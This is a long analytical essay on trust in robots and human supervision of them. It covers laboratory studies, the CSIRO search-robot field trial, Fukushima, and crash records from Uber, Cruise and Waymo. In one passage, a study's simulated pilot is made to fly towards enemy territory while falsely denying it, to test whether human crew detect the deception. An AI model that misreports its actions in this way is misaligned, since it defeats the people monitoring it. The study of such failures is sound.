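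The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where another piece belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each of the three failures once.

Trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. Whether the later failures were the same or different made no significant difference to trust. The researchers write in their summary that trust fell less when the same failure recurred, but their statistical tests support this only for perceived intelligence, and only after the second failure, not the third.

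Predictability may still matter over longer periods. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions, even though it kept making errors at the same rate. They also mention professional dancers who came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. Three failures in half an hour give people little time to learn a pattern. In the tangram task, knowing the pattern would not have helped them much, because they had to wait for the robot to finish its turn.

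### Distrust in a simulated drone crew

In most of these experiments one person works with one robot, but a failing robot may also affect how its human colleagues treat each other. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, looked for this effect in a simulated drone crew of three. Participants served as the navigator, who planned the route, and the photographer, who took pictures of targets. They believed that the drone's pilot was a "synthetic agent", a computer program acting as a full member of the crew, but the pilot was actually a trained experimenter who typed with a restricted vocabulary.

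In an earlier study by the same group, crews with a real synthetic pilot, a computer program, performed as well as all-human crews but communicated and coordinated less well. The later experiment tested how such crews cope when things go wrong. Each of its 22 crews flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, over two sessions a week or two apart.

The researchers introduced three kinds of failure. The crew's shared display sometimes failed. At other times the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying that it was doing so. To overcome the attack, the navigator or photographer had to notice the wrong course and report it.

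The crews overcame 65% of the display faults and 64% of the misunderstandings, but only nine of the 22 crews (41%) overcame the attack. The navigators had learned in training which waypoint to avoid and what to do if the drone headed there, but most crews still failed to deal with the attack in time. They had their own jobs, and the pilot's messages were false. An unsupervised robot that reports that all is well while doing something dangerous would put its co-workers in much the same position.

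Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 out of 5 between the first session and the second. Participants answered the second questionnaire soon after the cyber-attack, so the fall may not mean that trust declines steadily with experience. The overall difference between the sessions was also of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

Participants trusted each other more than they trusted the pilot. They were more comfortable giving a human colleague a critical task they couldn't monitor (3.63, against 2.67 for the pilot), and they wished more strongly for a way to monitor the pilot (4.18, against 3.30 for a human colleague). But in crews that performed badly, the humans also trusted each other less. Their wish to monitor their human colleague averaged 4.00, compared with 2.50 in the crews that performed best.

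Distrust of the pilot may have spread to the human colleague, perhaps because the photographer couldn't tell whether a bad photograph was due to the pilot's flying or the navigator's instructions. But crew members may also have lost trust in each other because they were doing badly. McNeese and colleagues sorted crews by performance afterwards, and this experiment had no all-human crews for comparison. They also found differences on only six of 25 questions, and some of those differences are likely to be due to chance. To test whether distrust spreads, researchers could give some crews a pilot that fails and others a pilot that doesn't, then compare how much the two humans in each crew trust one another.

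### Who gets the blame

Several parties can share the blame for a robot's failure. If a robot delivers a meal to the wrong house, the restaurant may blame the robot, the employee who loaded it, the company that runs it or the customer who typed the address. Centeio Jorge and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to blame automation for bad outcomes but are reluctant to credit it for good ones.

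More autonomy seems to move blame towards the robot. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds reported in 2006 that people gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and the blame, and gave themselves and other people less. For *Attributing Blame to Robots*, Furlough and colleagues later had people read about failures by teams of humans and robots and divide the blame between the human, the robot and the circumstances. Humans received the most blame overall. A robot without autonomy received almost as little as the circumstances, while an autonomous robot received almost as much as the human.

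This could encourage misuse, because staff who expect people to blame the robot for a wrong delivery have less reason to check the robot. But if an employer holds a nurse responsible for a robot's mistake, the nurse has a good reason to avoid the robot. People who only read about an accident have no robot to check or avoid, so their answers may not predict how staff would behave.

Co-workers may also blame themselves when the robot is at fault. Guo's participants built the figures themselves, so they could easily have thought they had misheard the faulty instruction. Guo had the teammate admit the mistake to prevent this. A robot can't admit a mistake it hasn't detected, and without a supervisor there may be nobody else who saw that the robot was at fault.

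### Apologies, explanations and repairs

A robot's designers may try to win back trust by having it apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. To test whether this works, researchers need a comparison group whose robot fails and offers no repair, because trust may recover anyway. All of Guo's participants heard an apology, an explanation and a promise and then had a successful round, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the words and the success. In the betting experiment, success alone was enough to win back trust.

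Tabatabaei and colleagues did include a robot that offered no repair. Each participant saw three responses, one for each failure:

- The robot carried on as if nothing had happened.
- The robot said that "something might have gone wrong", apologised, and asked the participant to make any fixes that were needed.
- The robot named the fault and apologised. If it had misplaced or dropped a piece, it also corrected the error.

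After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, participants trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged the problem, whether vaguely or precisely. After a freeze, acknowledging the problem made no significant difference. This fits the betting experiment, in which participants did not lose confidence in a robot that froze and then finished the job. A freeze that ends by itself leaves nothing for the person to correct, unlike a misplaced piece, which somebody has to move.

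Other experiments suggest that the way a robot tries to repair trust matters. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one by LeMasurier and colleagues in which a specific explanation worked better than a general acknowledgement, and one by Karli and colleagues in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. But in an experiment by Nesset and colleagues, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure. Lane and colleagues found that robots restored trust best when they corrected their mistakes without waiting for permission. That approach would suit a company with no supervisor to give permission, but a robot that has misunderstood the task could make things worse by correcting itself.

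A robot may not deserve the trust it regains after an apology. In the tangram experiment, the robot that could fix its own mistakes deserved more trust than the one that left them to the participant, because it left fewer failures for a person to catch. Tabatabaei and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the two, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. If the result holds, a company could win back its staff's trust with a stock apology while leaving them just as many mistakes to catch.

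## Field trials of robot teams with and without an operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compared search robots on the same courses with and without an operator in control. This is a more direct test of what a working robot team loses without an operator than laboratory experiments, which show how people react to a failing robot.

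The robots belonged to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Its team had tied for the top score in the 2021 final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by a US military research agency. Robots in the contest explored tunnels, caves and underground buildings and looked for objects such as ropes, drills and dummies representing survivors. Robinson and colleagues first reviewed four one-hour practice runs in caves. Operators had driven the robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, and the robots had detected 14 of the 16 objects the team found. Because the operators had intervened so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed an operator at all.

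### Twelve searches in Brisbane

The main trial had twelve 30-minute runs over three days at an outdoor test site. The researchers built three courses with ramps, stairs, loose ground and dead ends, and put 16 objects in each. Most runs used two tracked robots and one Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. One pair of runs had a second Spot.

Two operators, who had each done about 100 earlier runs, searched every course twice. In the first run they had full control and could drive a robot, give it a waypoint or tell the team to search one area first. In the second, the robots divided the search among themselves, and the operator could only check their detections and report the finds.

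| Measure | Operator in control | Robots on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, as stated in the paper | 90 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
| Ground covered, all runs (m²) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Distance travelled, all runs (m) | 9,455 | 8,324 |
| Mean time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Mean delay before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Mean further delay before the operator reported it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
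| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

With an operator in control, the teams found 11% more objects, covered 11% more ground and travelled 14% further than without one. The paper's percentages are slightly lower because they are relative to the average of the two conditions. The teams missed six objects with an operator and 15 without, which is a proportionally larger gap.

### One narrow passage made most of the difference

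The paper also lists every object in every run, and those lists give a different total.

| Missions | Course | Found with operator in control | Found by robots on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

The stated figure of 81 adds up only if it includes two Mission 8 objects that the operator confirmed after the 30 minutes ended, and the paper says these did not score. The operators' advantage was therefore probably 11 objects rather than nine.

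Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the 11 extra objects found with an operator. In the other five pairs, the teams found 76 of 80 objects with an operator and 72 without, and three of those pairs were tied. The three untied pairs, including Missions 5 and 6, all favoured the operator. If operators made no difference, three untied pairs would all favour the same side a quarter of the time. With results this variable, the researchers would have needed about 20 pairs to have a good chance of confirming an average advantage of this size.

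In Mission 6, an added obstacle had narrowed the entrance to one part of the course. According to the operator, one robot got through the gap but then stopped exploring because its software generated no new task on the other side. Another robot caught on temporary fencing and lost about seven minutes. The team went almost 13 minutes without detecting anything it could score. The operator thought that a short push past the obstacle, or a couple of waypoints, would have been enough.

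A remote assistant could have done that in a minute without watching the rest of the run. But an assistant waits for a request, and this robot, which had got through the gap and had nothing left to do, may not have detected that anything was wrong.

Another autonomous team did well even on this course. In Mission 8, it found 14 of the same 16 objects in time and was detecting the last two as time ran out. Having an operator added about two objects a run on average, but hardly any of the runs were close to that average. The operator usually added little or nothing, and once doubled the score. A company that tests an unsupervised robot on five good days could easily conclude that paying a supervisor was unnecessary.

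### Slower reports and harder work

Operators in control drove the robots by hand for an average of only about two minutes a run. For 70% of the mission time, the robots carried out tasks that the operator had steered them towards and handled the detailed navigation themselves. The operator's guidance seems to have helped early on, since the team with an operator made its first detection sooner in all six pairs, though by only three or four seconds in two of them.

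The same operators were slower to deal with what the robots found. In Mission 1, a robot detected the dummy survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the detection for another ten minutes and reported it after 13 minutes 50 seconds. In Mission 2, the autonomous run, the robots took more than four minutes to find the dummy, but the operator reported it six minutes earlier than in Mission 1, which would have been better for a real casualty.

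Part of this difference comes from the order of the runs. By the second run the operator had already seen the objects on that course and could recognise them faster. The operators were also not instructed to report quickly. Still, an operator has to divide attention between directing robots and reading their reports, and Robinson and colleagues suggest that operators either control fewer robots or do less of the directing so that they can respond quickly.

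Operators rated the runs they controlled as significantly more demanding, mentally and physically, and as needing more effort. One operator described the autonomous runs as less stressful but more frustrating, because they could see a robot going wrong and weren't allowed to help. Operators' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

### Two safety events against three

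The paper reports that safety events were 34% less frequent with an operator in control, but there were only five events in total, so this is very weak evidence that operators reduce them. If operators had no effect, the autonomous runs would still have at least three of the five events half the time. The data are compatible with autonomous robots having anywhere from one-sixth to 18 times as many events as supervised ones.

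The count also depends on what the researchers included. One of the three autonomous events was a Spot falling over, after which nobody pressed the emergency stop. Counting only actual stops makes it two against two. They left out another stop, in Mission 8, because the robot had walked into an area that staff had meant to close off, so they blamed the course. (The paper's intervals between events are also about twice as long as 30-minute runs allow. Two events in 570 robot-minutes is one every 285 minutes, and three is one every 190.)

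Safety staff followed every robot in both conditions and could press the stop if a robot was about to damage itself, a building or a person. The trial therefore can't measure exposure to failure, because someone was always there to intervene. The staff's presence also changed what the operators did. One operator admitted to not concentrating much on safety because "I know there's people watching them". That is a sensible division of labour while the safety staff are there, but it suggests that a company that removes only the safety staff and relies on the operator to replace them could get less protection than it expects until the operator adjusts.

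### How much was left of the operator

The autonomous teams still had an operator, who confirmed every find. CSIRO's detectors raised many false alarms because the engineers had set them to miss as little as possible in unfamiliar places. The contest limited how many reports a team could submit, so a team without a human reviewer would have wasted many of them. The trial compares robots that a person directs with robots that a person only assists. The second arrangement is closer to Baemin's in Seoul than to full autonomy.

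Some of the rules favoured one side or the other:

- During autonomous runs, operators could not correct a robot's mistake about what an object was or where it lay, even if the pictures made it obvious. In Mission 1, an operator had used the map to help score at least one object in this way. Some of the 11 extra finds may therefore reflect better checking, not better driving.
- The run with an operator in control always came first. This gave the operator no advance knowledge of the course in that run and some in the next. But if the robots had any wear or damage from the first run, they took it into the second.
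- Staff had placed the communication relays beforehand. In a real search the operator decides where robots should drop them, so a fully autonomous team would have had one more problem to solve.

Both operators were also experts who had worked with these robots for at least two years, so the trial is a good test of what operators can add at their best but can't reliably predict what a new hire would add.

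### What the operators learned by watching

After watching the autonomous runs, both operators said that the robots were more capable than they had thought. One, who had seen the robots find 13, 14 and 16 objects without help, concluded that an operator should "leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". The other, whose autonomous runs found 15, seven and 14, also gained confidence but complained more about missed areas and risky terrain. Two operators are too few to generalize from, but their trust seems to have followed the performance they saw.

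Disuse of the robots' autonomy caused direct harm in an earlier cave run, outside the trial. One operator recalled that the operators had lost confidence in the autonomy and taken over by hand. The robots rolled over, and the team damaged its hardware.

The operator suggested that newcomers start by watching the robots work alone. That is probably good training as long as it includes runs like Mission 6. In Mission 12, the robots detected all 16 objects in 25 and a half minutes, nearly four minutes sooner than with an operator in control, and a newcomer who saw only that run might learn to rely on them too much. Trusting the robots more also didn't mean understanding them better, since both operators still sometimes couldn't tell what a robot was trying to do.

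Whether an intervention helps also depends on who makes it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people on a simulator that ran the same robot software. Each person watched a robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by setting a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much more ground the robot covered.

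Interventions by experienced and intermediate users significantly increased coverage over what the robot managed alone, but interventions by the 11 novices did not. Novices stepped in earlier, often before the robot had time to free itself, yet they were as confident as the experienced users (7.0 out of 10, against 6.8). Intermediate users were much less confident, at 4.2. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with any of the three groups, because it had no serious trouble until it took a wrong turn near the end, and few people noticed the mistake.

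The experiment put novices at a disadvantage by allowing only one intervention, because someone who used it too early had none left when the robot really got stuck. There were also only five experienced users, and the statistical tests seem to treat each person's four tunnels as coming from four different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that any person at a screen is better than none. If it replaces a few experts with a larger pool of new staff, it may still pay for supervision without getting the benefit.

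### Driving by hand at Fukushima

Operators in a real disaster may not use autonomy at all. After the tsunami of March 2011 caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers used robots to inspect the reactor buildings. Many had only brief training and drove for hours in protective suits. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* reports that they steered entirely by hand, although the robots had various autonomous functions, and attributes this to a lack of trust in autonomy. If that is right, exhausted beginners did work the robots could have done, which would be a serious case of disuse.

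The evidence is second-hand, since the paper takes the claim from an earlier publication. Distrust was also not the only reason robot capabilities went unused. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency had built robots for this kind of emergency. According to Kawatsuma (2017), they were still in their shipping containers, unmaintained for lack of money, and nobody was trained to operate them. The agency had abandoned another robot. A review of the robots' work at Fukushima, *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident*, lists organisation and how operations were set up among the main lessons.

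Engineers may also have planned from the start for people to drive some of the robots by hand. Tohoku University's *Disaster response robot "Quince"*, about a robot that explored the reactor buildings, describes work on a joystick that lets operators feel the robot's posture on rubble. This work suggests that the engineers expected a person to drive the robot.

This counts as disuse only if we also know that the autonomous functions would have coped with the damaged buildings, and nobody ran that comparison. A decade later, one of the best search teams in the world lost half its finds on a test course after an obstacle narrowed a passage. A robot that stopped like that inside a reactor building would have been very hard to retrieve. The workers' distrust of the autonomy available in 2011 may have been well calibrated, at least in the worst areas, even if they could have used more of it on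 clear floors.

### How much an operator needs to know

An operator can leave robots alone for most of a run and still be essential for one minute of it. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues at CSIRO (2025) try to describe this in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* by separating the situation awareness an operator has from the awareness the task requires at that moment. Much earlier work assumed that more awareness is always better.

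In interviews, 16 people who regularly worked with robots in search and rescue, farming, mining, manufacturing, crafts and surgical training all agreed that the required level changes during a mission. It rises in unfamiliar or dangerous places, under time pressure and when one person handles more robots. It falls when the robot is reliable and as people get to know the site. More autonomy usually lowers it too, but two interviewees described a robot that could change its own level of autonomy, which meant they also had to judge whether it had chosen well.

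Operators make different mistakes depending on how their awareness differs from what the task requires. If they don't notice promptly that a robot needs help, they act late or not at all. If they misread the situation, they may take over needlessly, as the operators in the cave seem to have done. Partial awareness leaves them confused about what the robot is doing. Being aware of more than the task requires tires them and leaves less attention for other work.

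This partly answers the worry that operators know less as robots improve, because an operator can lose track of a robot that is coping well without harming the task. But somebody has to notice when the task suddenly requires more awareness, and noticing itself takes awareness. One of the Brisbane operators learned of a robot's motor fault only by checking on it and seeing that it hadn't moved, and asked for an alert. In *Measuring Situational Awareness latency in Human-Robot Teaming experiments*, Senaratne, Pitt and colleagues propose measuring this delay, from the moment the robot needs help to the moment the supervisor realises it. For a remote assistant with 20 robots, the delay may be a more useful measure than any score for general awareness.

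Interviews can't show how much awareness is enough. The researchers explained the concept to their interviewees and asked how the required level changes, a leading question because it assumes that the level changes. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked in robotics research or engineering. The researchers also excluded applications such as restaurant delivery robots, on the grounds that people don't really collaborate with these robots, so the study provides little evidence about how much a waiter or a nurse needs to know.

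### Newer evidence and better robots

The 2026 studies closest to the Brisbane trial did not repeat its comparison in the field. Jiang and colleagues used a simulator, and another experiment gives reason for caution about simulators. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to guard computer servers in two university buildings with the help of patrol robots. Half walked around the real buildings, and half used an on-screen copy of them.

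The two groups performed about equally well and gave the robots similar trust scores, but they worked differently. In the real buildings, most people stayed in the monitoring room and wanted to see an intruder themselves before believing an alert. They compared the robots to security cameras and pagers. People in the virtual buildings patrolled more, accepted alerts without checking them and spoke of the robots as assistants. These differences come from interviews and spoken comments, and the researchers who sorted the comments knew which group each person was in. If the differences are real, people check less when checking only means moving a figure on a screen, so simulators may exaggerate misuse in a way that performance and trust scores don't reveal.

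Robots have improved since the Brisbane trial, and one operator said at the time that the autonomy had already advanced a great deal in the previous six to 12 months. Baemin's delivery robots now rarely need help, but they repeat known routes, whereas search robots enter unmapped places. A gap of nine or 11 objects in 96 is therefore probably a poor estimate of what an operator would add to a search team now.

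The uneven pattern is more likely to have lasted. Better software should make passages like the one in Mission 6 rarer, so that operators add nothing in a larger share of runs, but it will not necessarily make the remaining failures smaller or easier for the robot to recognise. Rarer failures also mean that it will take more runs to measure how much the operator helps. If one run in 50 goes badly wrong, a trial of six autonomous runs has nearly a nine in ten chance of including no such run.

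## Crash investigations and incident records from driverless vehicles

Driverless cars cover enough distance to show rare failures that a field trial with a handful of robots is too small to show. They are also a large-scale example of removing an on-board supervisor from robots. Companies usually test their cars with a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong, and several now run cars with nobody in that seat. Passengers and pedestrians are not full teammates, because they have no part in the car's task. Police officers and roadworkers come closer, since they do their own jobs on the road and depend on the cars to respond to them.

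### A safety driver who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving software, with a safety driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

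| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and labelled her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; never predicted that she would enter the car's path | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
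| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path; began a one-second delay before any emergency response | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Lost control to the operator | Began to steer left, at 39 mph |

The software tracked the woman for more than five seconds without detecting that she was walking across the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

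Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car warned the operator a fifth of a second before impact. Uber had reduced unnecessary braking and swerving by leaving the hardest emergencies to the operator and giving her almost no help in noticing them.

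An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimates that the operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The lower figure looks cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. A car braking that hard from 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking, so even a driver who first saw the woman on the final straight had nearly three seconds to react.

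Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

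### The operator's attention and the company's part

The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and on an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no activity from her.

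The Uber operator had completed at least three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and earned a performance award. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. Theorists expect long runs of uneventful trips to wear down a monitor's attention. Still, she was looking down for only a third of the trip, so she might well have caught a failure at another moment, though one crash can't show how many she would have caught.

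The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. This ranking is debatable. The operator broke a clear rule against using a phone, and streaming a show is much more deliberate than most lapses of attention. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and described humans as very poor at watching automated systems for failures. If so, changing the arrangement that relied on a person to watch the car would have done more to prevent the next crash than replacing the operator.

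About five months earlier, Uber had weakened human supervision by cutting the operators in each test car from two to one. Until then, one had watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. The second operator could also watch the road and, in the NTSB's view, reminded the first what the job was. A lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

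Every Uber car had a camera facing the operator, so managers could have noticed inattention, but they rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It usually checked the video only after somebody reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. The company had good reason to know that its operators were not always supervising the cars, yet it removed half of them while switching off Volvo's emergency braking. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this looks like abuse of automation.

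Uber's other incidents show that a safety driver's attention rarely decides the outcome. Apart from the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind, and in two a pedestrian vandalised it. In the remaining two, one car struck a bent post and another hit a parked car after the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. The latter is recorded as a crash, although the operator's takeover may have prevented a worse one.

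### Why Google gave up on drivers as monitors

Google had run into the same problem before Uber began testing. In the autumn of 2012 it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project, who used them on the freeway part of their commute. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published when the robotaxi company was still a Google project, reports that the volunteers promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew that a camera was filming them. One of them still turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back seat.

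Google considered ways of keeping drivers engaged but was discouraged by evidence of how slowly people took over. In a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study cited in the account, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In a US government study, some took up to 17 seconds, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at highway speed. According to the account, Google decided to develop cars that would need no human intervention because of these delays and because such cars could carry people who are unable to drive.

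John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later showed reporters some of the videos, in which people put on makeup, used their phones and slept at up to 56 mph (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). Krafcik said that drivers found it hard to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness", which is close to what researchers call situation awareness. Dave dates the filmed tests to 2013, and reports that the company changed course within a couple of days of the nap. Crider (2020) quotes Krafcik as saying that it shut the project down after a few weeks.

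None of these accounts includes the number of volunteers, how often they looked away or how many takeovers they missed. A company that sells driverless rides also benefits from the belief that drivers make bad monitors. Even so, people usually behave better when they know their employer is filming them, so ordinary customers would probably have been less careful than the volunteers.

Google's decision concerned drivers who buy or borrow a car and want to relax in it. It did not rule out paid supervisors, and Waymo still uses trained specialists behind the wheel for some tests. These specialists have fewer other things to do than a commuter, and they can lose their jobs for sleeping. The Tempe operator had the same incentives, which suggests that pay and training help only if somebody also checks that the supervisor is watching.

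### A crash with nobody on board

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi, which had no one inside, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to a letter from the California Department of Motor Vehicles quoted by The Drive. She was injured but survived.

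The car pulled over, which is a sensible response to a minor collision, because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact (Fortune, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent traced the decision to three errors. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

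Cruise had remote staff who could check on a car after an impact. The Autopian quotes an interviewer's notes in which one remote worker recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV [autonomous vehicle]". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Fortune reports that an internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw on the evening of the crash.

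Even a remote worker who saw the crash probably could not have stopped the dragging in time. A car covers 20 feet in two seconds at a steady 7 mph, or in about four if it accelerates steadily to that speed from a standstill. In the Virginia Tech study, drivers already sitting in the car needed five to eight seconds to regain control. A remote worker would also have had to connect to the car, interpret the pictures and send a command. The engineers could have allowed more time by programming the car to stay put after hitting a person until someone had checked underneath.

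A safety driver might not have prevented the first impact, but would probably have prevented the dragging. Even the distracted operator in Tempe braked 0.7 seconds after her car hit the pedestrian. An impact gets the attention of someone who has been watching television, and a person who has just felt a body strike the car is unlikely to drive on to the kerb. On-board supervisors may therefore be better at limiting the harm from a crash than at preventing it. Boredom should reduce their ability to limit harm much less than their ability to prevent crashes.

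Removing the safety driver also removes a witness. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced on 24 October that the department had suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. In its order, the DMV objected to how the car had behaved and to Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover at a meeting the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 employees and contractors. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the evidence did not establish that staff had meant to mislead regulators. Staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event but had not mentioned the dragging.

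Smith (2024) cautions that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Regulators depended on Cruise for almost all of the evidence, whatever the company intended. In Tempe, investigators could compare the operator's account with the car's data, and the two did not match.

### How remote assistance differs from supervision

An on-board supervisor is responsible for one car, can watch the road continuously and can brake without waiting for a connection. A remote assistant mostly waits for requests. If a delivery truck is blocking a lane, the car may stop and send pictures, and the assistant may suggest a way round, but the software still does the driving. Some companies also use remote operators who can steer or stop the car themselves. These operators have more control than an assistant, but they work from a delayed and partial view, and their own mistakes are a new source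 of crashes.

A remote assistant who waits for the car to request help would have been too late in Tempe, where the software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, the software detected a collision but misclassified it. Remote assistance suits cars that have stopped somewhere safe and cannot find a way to continue, so it can solve most of a fleet's everyday problems but catch hardly any of the failures that injure people.

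It also works less well when many cars need help at the same time. Suppose one assistant covers 20 cars, and each car needs two minutes of help every ten hours. The assistant is busy about 7% of the time, so most requests get an immediate answer. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 20 cars send requests at once, the last one waits 38 minutes. These numbers are invented, but Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of Waymo cars stopping at intersections during a power outage and getting stuck at railway crossings.

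If the cars lose their connection completely, the assistant can't catch any failures until the connection returns. The harm then depends on what the cars do on their own. A car that pulls into a parking space is a nuisance, but one that stops on a railway crossing could kill its passengers. With twenty safety drivers, no car would have to wait for help, because each driver could move a car immediately without using the network.

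Human drivers make many of their mistakes independently, but a fault in shared software may cause every car that runs it to misread the same road layout. Exposure to failure then grows with the size of the fleet until somebody notices the fault and withdraws the cars. The company can withdraw all the cars at once and correct the fault in every one with a single update, which nobody can do for human drivers. Remote staff may be more useful for spotting such a pattern across the fleet than for rescuing any one car.

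### Waymo's return to supervised freeway driving

Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen occasions on which its cars had entered closed work zones. It resumed the rides later that year. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

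The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and made the decision public six days later. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets as well. It told Paoletto that the incident on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

People were at risk even though no one was injured. Road crews work on a closed carriageway because they expect no traffic. If a car does not recognise the closure, the people in its way have to react. The officer on Interstate 280 took a serious risk to do what was in effect a supervisor's job.

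*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both passenger service and driverless testing, but Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. California has restored the on-board supervisor on the roads where the failures occurred while letting cars run without one elsewhere. This is a reasonable compromise, since a closure usually has cones and signs that an attentive person can see well in advance, so a supervisor should be good at catching this failure. Before freeway rides resume, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

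The earlier recall shows the risk of relying on repairs alone. Waymo knew about the fault, changed its cars and put them back on freeways, but the DMV still found recurring incursions. Growth can also hide progress, because a company that doubles its mileage while cutting failures per mile by a third will still have a third more failures in total. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described this kind of expansion in August, with cars in 15 US cities meeting situations for which they had no scripted response.

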